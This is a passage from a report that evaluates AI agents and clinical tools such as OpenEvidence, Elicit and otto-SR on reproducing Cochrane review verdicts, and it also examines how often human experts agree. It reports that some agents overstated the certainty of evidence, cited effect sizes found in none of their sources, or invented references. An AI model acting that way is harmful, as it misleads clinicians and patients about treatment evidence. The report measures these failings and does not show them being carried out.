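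At least one newer model has done better. In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested seven models on 185 reviews published between July 2025 and September 2026, again with the review hidden. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. These reviews differ from those in the original test, but Kimi K3, an open model, scored 0.308 on 100 of the older reviews and 0.323 on the newer ones, so the two sets seem about equally hard. The improvement from 0.337 to 0.411 is therefore probably real, unless GPT-6.1 Sol had seen some of the earlier reviews among the 185 in training.

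The differences among the other six are weaker evidence of quality. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 48% of the reference facts, more than any other model, but had the lowest precision, 0.264. Some users would prefer a fuller answer with additional material, which F1 penalises.

Every system except DR Tulu scored lower on questions about treatments than on questions from other types of review, such as those on prognosis. Treatment questions made up 238 of the original 268.

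### The audit of Google and OpenEvidence

Jung and colleagues put the same 268 questions to three services that the public or clinicians use, with nothing blocked:

| Service | Precision | Recall | F1 | Answers with at least one contradicted fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 | 50.8% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 | 59.0% |

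OpenEvidence did best, slightly ahead of o3-deep-research with the review findable. It still left out about half of the reference facts.

The alarming figures in the last column depend heavily on answer length. Only 3% of OpenEvidence's facts contradicted the review, but with nearly 30 facts per answer, many answers contain at least one contradiction. The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If it wrongly marked 2% of facts as contradicted, about 45% of 30-fact answers would contain at least one fact wrongly marked as contradicted. An error rate of that size is plausible, given how often the doctors disagreed. The 50.8% figure is therefore weak evidence that half of OpenEvidence's answers would mislead a doctor.

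Some of the errors that Jung and colleagues found in agents' answers are clearly serious. Gemini 3 Pro reported "high-quality evidence" that the DASH diet, an eating plan designed to lower blood pressure, prevents cardiovascular disease. The Cochrane reviewers had called the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, based on evidence of low to very low certainty.

An example about bleeding inside the brain is more debatable. The answer from o3-deep-research was that early open surgery brought no statistically significant improvement, while the reviewers concluded that surgery to remove the clot may reduce deaths and improve recovery. A patient would draw opposite conclusions from these, but the reviewers considered a wider group of operations. A result that isn't statistically significant is also compatible with a possible benefit, as the earlier pooling example showed.

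Jung and colleagues blame synthesis more than search. They read 20 randomly chosen agent logs and found synthesis errors in 18 and errors in finding or choosing sources in six. Some agents reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. The logs come from the benchmark's own agents, so we can't tell from them why Google's services did badly. A search may also miss a review that is on the web.

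### A marking scheme with penalties

Gumus's questions are narrower. Each of the 65 concerns one comparison and one main outcome, and the agent must give the direction of the effect, its size, the GRADE certainty, the harms and the sources. It can search PubMed and Europe PMC and read abstracts. A language model then marks the answer on these criteria, except that software checks the citations for the six-point penalty:

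| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct direction of effect | +3 |
| Estimate and interval consistent with the review | +2 |
| GRADE certainty within one level of the review | +2 |
| Wording that matches the certainty | +1 |
| A reason the reviewers gave for lower certainty, where there is one | +1 |
| At least two relevant sources that the agent retrieved | +2 |
| Correct result for harms or a second outcome, where there is one | +1 |
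| Citing a source that it never retrieved | −6 |
| Citing an irrelevant source as support | −4 |
| Overclaiming, such as certainty two levels too high | −3 |
| Recommending treatment for a specific patient, or straying from the question | −3 |
| Refusing to answer | −2 |

The score is:

score = max(0, points earned − penalties) / points available

Each question is worth 10 to 12 points. On a 12-point question, an agent would earn 3 points for getting the direction right, 2 for rating the certainty within one level of the correct rating, and 2 for citing two relevant trials. If it earned no other points, it would score 7/12, or 0.58, just below Gumus's pass mark of 0.6.

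Gumus ran four open-weight agents, whose models anyone can download, on a single laptop. Each agent answered all 65 questions three times with the review findable and 40 of them once with the review hidden:

| Agent | Review findable | Review hidden | Answers submitted with review hidden | Average for submitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 0.895 | 0.432 | 27 of 40 | 0.640 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0.888 | 0.570 | 39 of 40 | 0.584 |
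| Qwen3.8 | 0.876 | 0.434 | 31 of 40 | 0.560 |
| Ornith 1.5 | 0.839 | 0.320 | 20 of 40 | 0.621 |

When their searches could turn up the review, the agents rarely got the direction of the effect wrong (3% to 7% of attempts). They lost the point for wording most often, in 19% to 33% of attempts. The wording rule follows GRADE practice, which calls for a plain statement when certainty is high, "probably" or "likely" when it is moderate, "may" or "might" when it is low, and something like "very uncertain" when it is very low. In 92% of the attempts that lost this point, the agent named an acceptable certainty level but described the effect in words that didn't fit it.

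An agent loses only one of the 10 to 12 points for wording a finding too strongly, so it could do this every time, get everything else right and still average above 0.9 on this test.

### Reading the review makes most of the difference

The agent gave 769 answers in the 780 attempts where it could have found the review. It had read the review for 639 of these answers, and only 15 of them failed (2.3%). All 15 failed because of citation penalties and would have passed on medical content alone. The agent never retrieved the review for 114 answers, and 34 of those failed (29.8%).

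The agents didn't miss the review at random, so some of the difference in scores could come from harder questions. But on the 42 questions where some attempts found the review and others missed it, the answers written after reading it scored 0.32 higher on average, most likely because the agent had found the review. In one failed answer, Qwen3.8 read a 2020 Cochrane review that was marked in its record as replaced by newer reviews. It didn't look for them, and it reported low certainty where the current reviewers have high certainty that the treatment makes no difference.

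On average, the agents retrieved only 4% to 6% of the papers in the reviews' reference lists. Gumus points out that this condition therefore mostly measures whether an agent finds the newest synthesis and reports it faithfully. Doing that is useful but much easier than writing a review.

### How firm are Gumus's scores?

When the review was hidden, many of the low scores came from unfinished attempts. Each agent had 40 messages to search, read and answer, and 43 of the 160 attempts ended with no answer. In these attempts, the agents kept rewording their searches instead of reading papers.

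Gumus reran three agents with a limit of 80 messages on the 24 questions where any agent had hit the original limit of 40. Muse Glimmer rose from 0.275 to 0.569 and Ornith 1.5 from 0.113 to 0.400. Qwen3.8 rose from 0.379 to 0.451, which could be chance. Nemotron 3.5 Super had scored 0.562 on those questions with 40 messages, so its clear lead over Muse Glimmer disappeared. All three agents still scored far lower than they had when they could find the review. Some of that gap may be impossible to close, since an agent that reads only abstracts can't always reconstruct a pooled estimate.

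The judging is also provisional. Gumus drafted the marking scheme from the reviews' abstracts, and physicians haven't finished checking it or graded any answers. A second judge model agreed with the first on 94% of decisions when agents could find the review. But on a set of mostly clean-room answers, the second judge penalized 43% of answers for irrelevant sources, while the first penalized 1%, and this changed the agents' ranking.

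The heaviest penalty is also questionable. It was applied to ten answers for citing a paper that the agent had never retrieved, but eight of these citations were typos in the number of a paper it had retrieved. Nine of the ten answers would otherwise have passed.

These problems affect the rankings more than the main results. Under both judges, the agents lost the wording point in about 27% of answers. But Gumus tested no commercial models, and with only 65 questions, small differences between agents are weak evidence that one is better than another.

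### Why 0.5 on one test and 0.9 on the other?

When systems can find the Cochrane review, the best scores are 0.522 on SciConBench and 0.895 on EvidenceAgentBench. Differences in scoring and question scope probably explain most of this gap.

A review's conclusion might contain ten facts, four of them about the main outcome. If an agent reports those four correctly, along with six other correct facts from the body of the review, its precision in SciConBench is 1 and its recall is 0.4, so its F1 is 0.57. Under Gumus's scoring, an answer that covers the main outcome, its certainty and one harm can score 1.

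Gumus's instructions also require items found in a Cochrane abstract, such as the estimate, its confidence interval and the certainty of the evidence. An agent that finds the abstract can copy most of the answer from it. SciConBench requires a paragraph, and the agent has to guess which findings the reviewers stressed.

The choice of questions matters too. Gumus excluded reviews without a suitable effect estimate, and only ten of the 65 questions (15%) have "uncertain" or "insufficient" as the answer. In MedREQAL, which came from a broader set of Cochrane reviews, the share was 74%.

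Differences between the models explain less of the gap. No model took both tests, and Gumus's agents are more recent than the original systems in SciConBench. But GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also recent open models, scored only 0.469 and 0.445 in SciConBench even though they could find the review. Scoring the same answers with both methods would settle the question, but nobody has published such a comparison.

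Gumus's first criterion comes closest to measuring how often an agent gets a yes/no verdict right. When the agents could find the review, they stated the right direction in 93% to 97% of attempts. The figures of 0.5 and 0.9 are not shares of correct verdicts.

### Too sure, or not sure enough?

Jung and colleagues report that agents often overstate how certain the evidence is, even after retrieving the review. Gumus found what looks like the opposite. Among 17 failed answers written with the review hidden, 10 rated the evidence as less certain than the reviewers did, and only 2 overclaimed.

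Part of the explanation is that the agents in Gumus's clean room had abstracts of scattered trials, with no pooled estimate and no other Cochrane reviews. Several small trials with wide confidence intervals look like weak evidence until someone combines them. Gumus's coders attributed every low rating to a gap in the evidence available to the agent, so the agents accurately reported what they had read.

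Gumus deliberately included many low-scoring answers in the sample, which also affects the balance between cautious and overconfident ones. Cautious answers tend to fail, because an agent that says it can't tell whether a treatment works may lose three points for direction and two for certainty. An agent that overstates a finding may lose one point and pass. Of the 11 passing clean-room answers in the sample, 7 were too confident and 1 was too cautious. Across all 28, 9 were too confident and 11 were too cautious.

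Wording errors leaned towards overstatement in both conditions. Another model labelled every answer that had lost the wording point:

| Condition | Wording errors that were too strong |
|---|---|
| Review hidden | 55% |
| Review findable | 78% |
| Review findable, and the agent had read it | 86% |

In 114 of the 639 answers written after reading the review (18%), the agent stated the effect more strongly than the reviewers' certainty allowed. The two studies therefore agree that an agent tends to understate the reviewers' uncertainty when it has the review, which is the situation that matters most to users.

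AI models assigned all of these labels. When two of the models coded the same 20 transcripts, they agreed on the main type of error in only 12. Most of the disagreements were over whether to call a case excess caution or missing evidence.

Across both conditions, 92 of the 202 overstatements were plain statements that a treatment makes little or no difference. Such wording can change a yes/no verdict. When the evidence is of low certainty, "it makes no difference" suggests "refuted", whereas "it may make no difference" suggests "not enough information". Agents lost the wording point most often on questions with low-certainty evidence, in 48% of attempts.

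### Finding the studies

Agents that can't find the review have to find the trials. Elicit, a commercial research assistant, offers a mode designed for this. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested it in February and March 2025. They took the questions of four published reviews, two of them from Cochrane, and counted how many eligible studies Elicit included:

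| Subject of the review | Eligible studies | Elicit | Original search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping in young people | 58 | 16 (28%) | 56 (97%) |
| Cost-effectiveness of physical activity programmes | 51 | 13 (25%) | 50 (98%) |
| Vasodilator drugs in fertility treatment | 52 | 36 (69%) | 48 (92%) |
| Breast reconstruction after mastectomy | 45 | 16 (36%) | 41 (91%) |

On average, Elicit included 39.5% of the known eligible studies, and the original searches found 94.5%. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the original searches did, because it leaves out studies that both methods missed. Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the experts had missed, including four fertility trials that aren't indexed in MEDLINE or Embase, the two main medical databases.

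Elicit missed 125 of the studies in the original reviews. It searches Semantic Scholar, an index of well over 100 million papers, and keeps the 500 it ranks most relevant. By Lau and Golder's counts, 91 of the 125 never reached the 500, although at least 76 of those 91 were in the index. Elicit's screening removed the other 34 missed studies. The ranking and the limit of 500 therefore caused most of the misses. By comparison, the original team screened 6,308 records for the breast reconstruction review.

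Before screening, about 6% of Elicit's papers were eligible, against an average of 7.6% of the records from the original searches. Lau and Golder also report that 42% of Elicit's selections were eligible, but that figure is for its list after screening, so it isn't comparable with the 7.6%.

Elicit now advertises a version that also runs keyword searches and can gather up to 40,000 papers. The company reports that a single search retrieves 95% of the studies in a final review, but it doesn't name the reviews behind that figure. The figure could be right, since a higher limit would address the older version's main weakness, but it needs an independent test.

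Chatbots have also improved. In a test by 13 librarians in August and September 2024, 70% of ChatGPT's references didn't exist, compared with 3% of Perplexity's and none of OpenEvidence's (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*). The tools gave about five references per answer, and librarians who typed the same request mostly got different lists. On average, the chatbots that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026 still missed most of the studies in new Cochrane reviews, though ChatGPT cited more than half.

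Missing this many studies can make the system's overall answer less accurate. *MetaSyn* (2026), a benchmark built from meta-analyses in Nature Portfolio journals, tests systems end to end on 86 of them. One system that used keyword search included 45% of the right studies and got the direction of the result right 59% of the time. Its 96% screening accuracy means little because nearly all papers in such a search are irrelevant.

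Missing a few studies is usually less serious. Hamilton et al. repeated the searches, screening and data extraction of published reviews and didn't always get the same results, but the differences seldom changed the pooled estimate meaningfully. Elicit missed more than half of the studies in three of the four reviews, which is a larger loss.

A system must also extract the results of the trials it finds. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit's extractions from 20 trials with those of trained reviewers in August and September 2024. Only 4.3% of Elicit's entries were wrong, but for treatment effects, which a meta-analysis needs most, 19 of the 20 entries left out important information.

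### Workflows that outperform reviewers

Some developers report results that point the other way. The strongest come from otto-SR, which Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues describe in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, first released in June 2025. They compared it with graduate-level researchers on two of the slowest steps in a review:

| Task | otto-SR | Human researchers |
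|---|---|---|
| Screening: eligible studies kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening: ineligible papers rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extraction: accuracy | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The screening test covered 32,357 records from five reviews, and the extraction test covered 4,495 data points. The differences are too big to be chance in samples of this size.

Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analysis of all 12 reviews in one issue of Cochrane's journal. It found 114 eligible studies where the original reviews had 64, and in the typical review it wrongly excluded none. In the new analyses, the result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. In a conference abstract from May 2026, Cao calls this "superhuman performance" and estimates that otto-SR did about 12 years of work in two days.

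These results don't conflict with the low scores in SciConBench, because they concern different work. Screening starts from records a search has already returned, so a system that found half of the relevant studies and then screened them with 97% sensitivity would end up with less than half. The abstract that Price (2025) reproduced in a library news post described otto-SR as covering the workflow "from initial search to analysis", but the later version of the preprint reports tests of only screening, data extraction and risk-of-bias ratings.

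Two human reviewers also examined every discrepancy, according to the preprint, though the conference abstract leaves this step out. If otto-SR wrongly kept 2.1% of the 146,276 records in the Cochrane test, the same rate as in the screening test, someone would have to remove about 3,000 ineligible papers. The changes in significance therefore come from people and software working together, whereas the agents in SciConBench had no human help.

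The comparison of 114 studies with 64 also needs care, because otto-SR was updating the reviews and some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original searches. Any that the original reviewers overlooked, however, would make the reviews a less reliable standard. An agent that found those studies and reached a different conclusion would lose points in a benchmark that treats the published review as correct.

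The risk-of-bias results look surprisingly good. Cao and colleagues report agreement of 0.98 with the reference ratings on RoB 2, whereas Nyrhi and colleagues found kappas close to chance for four other models. But Cao and colleagues used Gwet's AC2, which can give credit for near misses and, unlike kappa, stays high when most trials get the same rating. They also corrected the published ratings before using them as the reference, which probably removed some human errors.

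Leakage is less of a problem for screening than for writing a conclusion, because knowing a review's conclusion doesn't reveal which of thousands of records its authors kept. A model could still have memorised a published review's reference list, so reviews newer than its training data would be a stricter test.

Lin and Yeh (2026) report no validation data for *meta-pipe*, open-source software that takes a review from the search to a draft manuscript. They estimate that it costs $15 to $30 per review of five to ten studies. The software looks for 12 patterns of overclaiming, and a person must approve the work at five points.

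To compare otto-SR directly with the agents in this section, researchers would have to give it only the question from a review its models can't have seen, then score its pooled result before anyone corrects it. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* page, the developers hadn't released the tool as of 2026, so outside researchers can't yet run that test.

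## How far do experts agree on the right verdict?

Benchmarks built on Cochrane reviews treat the reviewers' answer as correct. That is fair only if a second group of experts would usually reach the same verdict. The likelihood of agreement varies widely from question to question.

### Five clinicians check claims from Reddit

For *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) hired five medical experts to check health claims that patients had posted on Reddit. The aim was to find out how well a claim-checking system could possibly do. For each claim, software searched a database of about 800,000 trial abstracts and returned ten. The experts marked how well each abstract matched the claim's population, intervention and outcome, and whether it supported the claim. They then chose an overall verdict from six options: supports, partially supports, inconclusive, partially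 refutes, refutes, or no relevant abstracts. They could also give a second verdict based on their own clinical knowledge.

The experts checked 20 claims in three rounds. They met during each round to discuss their disagreements, and the researchers revised the task in response. Before the last round, the researchers used a language model to remove claims that no trial could ethically test, and they spelled out the population, intervention and outcome of each remaining claim.

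In the last round, five experts each judged five claims. Twenty of the 25 verdicts were "no relevant abstracts", and all five experts chose that label for three of the claims.

### What kappa measures

Two people who label claims at random will sometimes agree. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

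Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. Joseph and colleagues considered 0.5 a reasonable target for their task.

| What the experts judged in the last round | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Whether the abstract matches the claim's intervention | 0.714 |
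| Whether it matches the population | 0.416 |
| Whether it matches the outcome | 0.200 |
| Whether it is relevant overall | 0.155 |
| Whether it supports the claim | 0.170 |
| Overall verdict, from the abstracts | 0.124 |
| Overall verdict, from clinical knowledge | −0.184 |

The experts mostly agreed on which treatment the study in an abstract had tested. They began to disagree over whether the study had measured the right outcome, before they weighed the evidence.

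A kappa of 0.124 looks close to random, but the published figures imply that any two experts gave the same overall verdict about 70% of the time. "No relevant abstracts" made up 80% of the verdicts, so two experts choosing it at random that often would both choose it 64% of the time. The other labels bring chance agreement to about 66%:

kappa = (0.700 − 0.658) / (1 − 0.658) ≈ 0.12

Agreement on a label that nearly everyone uses adds little to kappa. The experts agreed completely on three claims. On the other two, pairs of experts gave the same verdict only about a quarter of the time.

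Cecil and Freedman (2026) report a more extreme case in *Beyond Majority Vote*. Pairs of medical experts decided whether 114 sections of chatbot answers contained a factual error. Both found an error in 90 sections, both found none in 2, and they disagreed on 22. They agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, was only 0.05, because experts who answer "error" 89% of the time would agree on about 80% of sections by chance. The sections were probably harder to judge than typical text, since earlier readers, or a reader and a model, had already disagreed on most of them.

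Neither number is enough by itself. Raw agreement can look high because one label dominates, and kappa can look low for the same reason.

### Does pineapple juice help with sinus problems?

One of the five claims came from a forum on cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that affects the lungs and sinuses. A user had read that pineapple juice reduces inflammation and helps with sinus problems, and asked whether anyone had tried it.

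The experts wanted to know how quickly the user expected the juice to work. They said that less inflammation alone would not show that the juice helps, and they doubted that anyone had run a trial of pineapple juice in people with cystic fibrosis.

Joseph and colleagues consider the claim technically false if the user meant relief within a few days, but they point out that experts could still differ on how false it is. One expert might call it a minor inaccuracy, since the juice may help a little over a longer period, and choose "partially refutes". Another might agree on the facts but call it a serious falsehood and choose "refutes", since someone could rely on juice when better treatments exist.

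Three of the other four claims were about possible side effects, such as whether Trikafta, a cystic fibrosis drug, causes dandruff. Trial abstracts rarely list minor side effects, so "no relevant abstracts" was a likely outcome.

### Should a system give a verdict at all?

Joseph and colleagues conclude that systems should not give a single verdict on claims like these. They want a system to talk with the user as a doctor would. It would ask what the user means, steer an unanswerable question towards a related one that researchers have studied, and decline to answer if there is none. Where experts would differ, it would explain their views without reducing them to one label.

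Another claim shows why the experts care about the user's intention. A patient taking medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) noticed that it seemed to stop working late in the menstrual cycle, and mentioned herbs that "regulate the cycle". A system could return a correct verdict on whether herbs do that, but the patient wanted the medication to work all month. The experts also thought the patient was wrong to link the medication's effect to the cycle, but disagreed about whether this should affect the verdict.

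The best evidence for the proposal is that the experts often accepted each other's written explanations even when they had chosen different labels. A label seems to lose information that the explanation keeps. But Joseph and colleagues did not build the conversational system, so nobody knows whether users would answer its questions or make better decisions afterwards. They acknowledge that the system would be slower and harder to run at scale.

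The study's design also made agreement unusually hard to reach. The claims were vague, there were only 20, and the experts could use only what an automatic search had found. When the researchers tried out the search on five claims, the abstracts scored an average of 1.7 for relevance, where 1 is irrelevant, 2 somewhat relevant and 3 relevant. Some of the "no relevant abstracts" verdicts may therefore reflect a poor search. The database also contained only randomized trials, which are a poor source of evidence on food and rare side effects.

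A claim from an earlier round suggests that a more specific question would have reduced disagreement. A patient with lupus, an autoimmune disease, wrote that a doctor had recommended the steroid prednisone to reduce inflammation in the kidneys. After reading the same ten abstracts, some experts concluded that the evidence supported or partially supported the claim, one concluded that the evidence partially refuted it, and one found no abstract relevant. This last expert reasoned that the trials had given prednisone to both groups and tested a second drug on top of it, so they could not show what prednisone itself does. Joseph and colleagues had left comparisons out of the claims because patients rarely state them. A question comparing prednisone with no prednisone would have left the experts much less room to disagree.

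Clinicians have agreed more on well-formed questions. The three who answered MedEvidence questions from the Cochrane reviewers' own studies had a kappa of 0.43. This figure and the one for the Reddit claims come from different people and labels, but they suggest that much of the disagreement over the Reddit claims came from the claims and the search. The argument for asking clarifying questions before answering is therefore strongest for systems that the public uses. If a parent asks whether the cholera vaccine works, for example, the system needs to ask the child's age before it can give a useful verdict.

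### Eight experts read the same trials

Experts can disagree even when the question is clear and the data are complete. In *The interpretation of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Shrier, Boivin and colleagues (2008) gave the trials of intravenous magnesium after a heart attack to eight researchers who had all published systematic reviews or meta-analyses. The trials came in order of publication, in six packages, each with a finished meta-analysis. After each package, the researchers said whether magnesium was now proven to help and whether they would recommend it.

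After ten trials with 3,685 patients, the pooled odds ratio for death was 0.66 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.81), where a value below 1 favors the treatment. Five of the eight experts considered the benefit proven, two were unsure and one disagreed.

The next package included a trial of about 50,000 patients that found no effect. The two usual ways of pooling the trials now gave different answers. The odds ratio was 1.02 (0.96 to 1.08) in a model that assumes one common effect, where the largest trial dominates, and 0.65 (0.48 to 0.87) in a random-effects model. Five researchers still thought the benefit was proven, and three did not. They split four to four on whether to recommend magnesium, because one of those five would still not recommend it.

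Their comments show that they weighed the evidence differently rather than misreading it. The sceptics included both cardiologists. One sceptic suspected that small trials with unfavourable results had gone unpublished, which would mean the earlier benefit was not real. Some supporters thought magnesium might work only in patients who had not received clot-dissolving drugs.

Shrier and colleagues chose magnesium because the large trial was already known to contradict the earlier meta-analyses, so most questions should produce less disagreement than this one. But three of the eight were unconvinced even before the large trial, when the results were fairly consistent.

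### How reliable are GRADE ratings?

GRADE's set headings should make reviewers' judgements of certainty more consistent. In Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), *From the Trenches*, pairs of experienced reviewers independently rated the evidence in three large reviews:

| Review | Ratings | Agreement on overall certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs for bronchiolitis, a lung infection in infants | 51 | Kappa 0.44 |
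| Treatments for torn shoulder tendons | 24 | 58% (no kappa) |
| Pain relief after hip fracture | 36 | Kappa 0.18 |

They could not calculate kappa for the shoulder review because one reviewer gave every comparison the same rating.

Agreement about precision was low in all three reviews, with kappas from 0.18 to 0.21. To decide whether a confidence interval is too wide, reviewers need to know how small an effect would still matter to patients, and for many outcomes nobody has settled this. Reviewers also disagreed about whether a single study is enough to raise a rating from "very low" to "low".

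GRADE was fairly new to many reviewers in 2012, and agreement can be higher. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, an umbrella review (a review of reviews), reports kappas of 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00 for three pairs of raters on the same team. Even so, a system that rates one level away from a Cochrane review may be no further off than a second reviewer would be, which supports Gumus's decision to accept such ratings as correct.

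### Separate reviews of the same question

Review teams also differ in which trials they choose to include. Useem, Brennan and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic Differences between Cochrane and Non-Cochrane Meta-Analyses on the Same Topic*, found 40 pairs of heart and circulation meta-analyses, one from Cochrane and one from elsewhere, that studied the same treatment and outcome and appeared within five years of each other. Only 129 (37.5%) of the 344 trials in these pairs appeared in both reviews in a pair.

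The results differed in 15 of the 40 pairs. In seven, only one result was statistically significant. In five, the estimates pointed in opposite directions, and in three they agreed on direction but differed more than twofold in size. The non-Cochrane reviews tended to report larger effects.

At most 12 of the 40 pairs would lead to different yes/no verdicts. The number may be lower, because two estimates on opposite sides of no effect can both be too uncertain to support a yes or a no.

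Bolland and Grey (2014), in *A Case Study of Discordant Overlapping Meta-Analyses*, compared seven meta-analyses from leading journals on whether vitamin D prevents fractures. Three, all by the same lead researcher, concluded that higher doses prevent fractures. Another three concluded that no dose prevents them unless people also take calcium. The seven meta-analyses included 25 trials in total, and no trial appeared in all seven.

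The reviews also took different numbers from the same trials. For one trial of more than 36,000 people, the Cochrane reviewers counted everyone and calculated a risk ratio for hip fracture of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.72 to 1.07). Another team used only some of the participants and got 0.78 (0.63 to 0.97). Only the second result is statistically significant. Of the 16 cases where reviews reported different results for a trial, 11 made vitamin D look better than the standard analysis would.

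Bolland and Grey considered the Cochrane review the most reliable of the seven, partly because it covered the most trials and usually analysed everyone who had been randomized, which supports using Cochrane as the yardstick. They also each classified the seven written conclusions as positive, mixed or negative, and agreed on every one. The disagreement therefore came from how the teams had reached their conclusions, rather than from how those conclusions were labelled.

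Conflicts like this are common enough that researchers write papers to resolve them. *How can clinicians choose between conflicting and discordant systematic reviews?* examines 21 papers that used the same published method to choose between reviews. Most compared two to seven reviews, and 18 were about bones and joints.

### What changes when a review is updated

Reviewers can also change their own conclusions when new trials appear. Three sources give an idea of how often this happens:

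| Reviews | Updates compared | Changed conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane reviews from 1998, followed to 2002 | 254 reviews | 23 (9%) |
| Cochrane reviews from 2010, followed to 2017 | 204 reviews | 8 (4%) |
| Reviews behind EvidenceAgentBench, published in 2026 | 29 questions | 11 (38%) |

The first row comes from *Investing in updating* (French, McDonald and colleagues, 2005), which counted a change only if it altered the meaning of the reviewers' conclusions. Many of these updates had added no studies. All 23 changes were among the 137 reviews that did add studies, a rate of 17%. The second row, from *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* (Bashir, Surian and Dunn, 2018), covers updated reviews with a meta-analysis of the main outcome. Most of these had no new trials in that analysis.

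Conclusions changed much more often in EvidenceAgentBench. Gumus recorded a different conclusion in the earlier version of the review for 11 of the 29 questions. This may be because the benchmark compares answers to specific questions, where even a modest change can count, and because reviewers may now be more likely to update a review when they expect new evidence to matter. With so few questions, some from the same review, the true rate could be much lower or higher.

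Reviewers may change a conclusion when they have more trials to work with, so a reference answer can be out of date even if it wasn't a mistake at the time. Bashir and colleagues found that reviewers had updated only 43% of the 2010 reviews by mid-2017.

### What could a perfect system score?

A simple calculation shows how much expert disagreement limits a system's score. Suppose that each question has one best verdict out of three, and that a team of experts reaches it with probability p. When a team misses it, it is equally likely to give either of the other two, and teams make their mistakes independently. Then:

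chance that two teams agree = p² + (1 − p)² / 2

A perfect system always gives the best verdict, so it matches a single team's answer with probability p. A system that is exactly as good as the experts matches them only as often as a second team would:

| Score of a system as good as a second team | Score of a perfect system |
|---|---|
| 60% | 75% |
| 70% | 83% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 95% |

If 12 of the 40 pairs that Useem and colleagues compared led to different verdicts, two teams would agree 70% of the time and a perfect system would score about 83%. Errors in turning conclusions into labels would lower that score to about 76% if 8% of labels were wrong, as in the sample checked for MedREQAL.

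These figures are rough, and the assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Teams that read the same trials probably share some mistakes, so they agree more often than their accuracy warrants, and the real limit would be lower. But some pairs of reviews differ because they covered different patients or lengths of follow-up. A question that specifies these should produce more agreement, which would raise the limit.

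The limit doesn't apply to a system that can find the reference review, since the system can score close to 100% by copying the review's answer. In a clean-room evaluation, a score well above the limit would be a reason to look for leakage.

A contested question may have no best verdict. The eight researchers split evenly on recommending magnesium, so "yes" and "no" would each match a randomly chosen expert half the time. In the last round of the Reddit study, no set of verdicts could have matched more than 20 of the 25 expert judgements, and a program that always answered "no relevant abstracts" would have matched 20. Benchmark makers could allow for this by collecting verdicts from several experts and giving credit in proportion to how many chose each one. A system would then earn half a point for either answer on magnesium, and a full point only where the experts all agree.

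## How reliable are the tools clinicians already use?

Expert reviewers disagree on some questions, so no tool can match all of them every time. Many doctors in the United States now use OpenEvidence to get answers while seeing patients. In an audit by Jung and colleagues, it left out about half of the reviewers' findings. Other researchers' tests of OpenEvidence have had conflicting results.

### What OpenEvidence is and who uses it

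OpenEvidence is a RAG system that draws on sources including PubMed papers and US drug labels, and links to them in its answers. The company also licenses content from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and JAMA, and advertising from drug and device companies pays for the service, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). Pharmacy Times (2026) lists Cochrane among the company's partners. OpenEvidence answers in paragraphs, so a doctor who asks a yes/no question has to infer the verdict.

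In October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published in JAMA the first large study of its use. According to the summary in Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), 952,008 US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265.

Roughly a third of physicians' questions were about treatment, and 13.9% were about diagnosis. The share of questions outside the doctor's own specialty ranged from 35% in one specialty to 88% in emergency medicine, where doctors see patients with every kind of problem.

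The study is evidence only of popularity, because the researchers did not measure whether the answers were right or changed anyone's care. Three of the authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses its content to the company, as the French-language summary *OpenEvidence* (2026) points out. Neither fact casts much doubt on the counts, which come from the company's own records.

### An early comparison, from 2024

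Low, Jackson and colleagues put 50 questions to five systems in *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024). Three were general models of the time (ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro 1.5). The other two were OpenEvidence and ChatRWD, which answers a question by running a new analysis on the records of 63 million patients. Nine physicians judged the answers.

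OpenEvidence gave answers rated as relevant and based on good evidence for 24% of the questions, compared with 2% to 10% for the general models and 58% for ChatRWD. OpenEvidence invented no references. About a quarter of ChatGPT's references and more than 40% of Claude's and Gemini's could not be found on PubMed.

Most of the researchers worked for Atropos Health, the company that makes ChatRWD, and the physicians knew which system had written each answer. The researchers also chose only questions that a comparison of patient groups could answer, which suits ChatRWD. By the reported percentages, 23 of the 50 questions had no obvious match in the literature, and OpenEvidence did well on only two of those. Of the 27 questions with published studies, the physicians considered OpenEvidence's answers good enough to act on for 13 and ChatRWD's for 10.

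If no study has addressed a question, "not enough information" is the correct verdict from the literature. Systems got no credit in this test for declining to answer.

### Opposite results in June 2026

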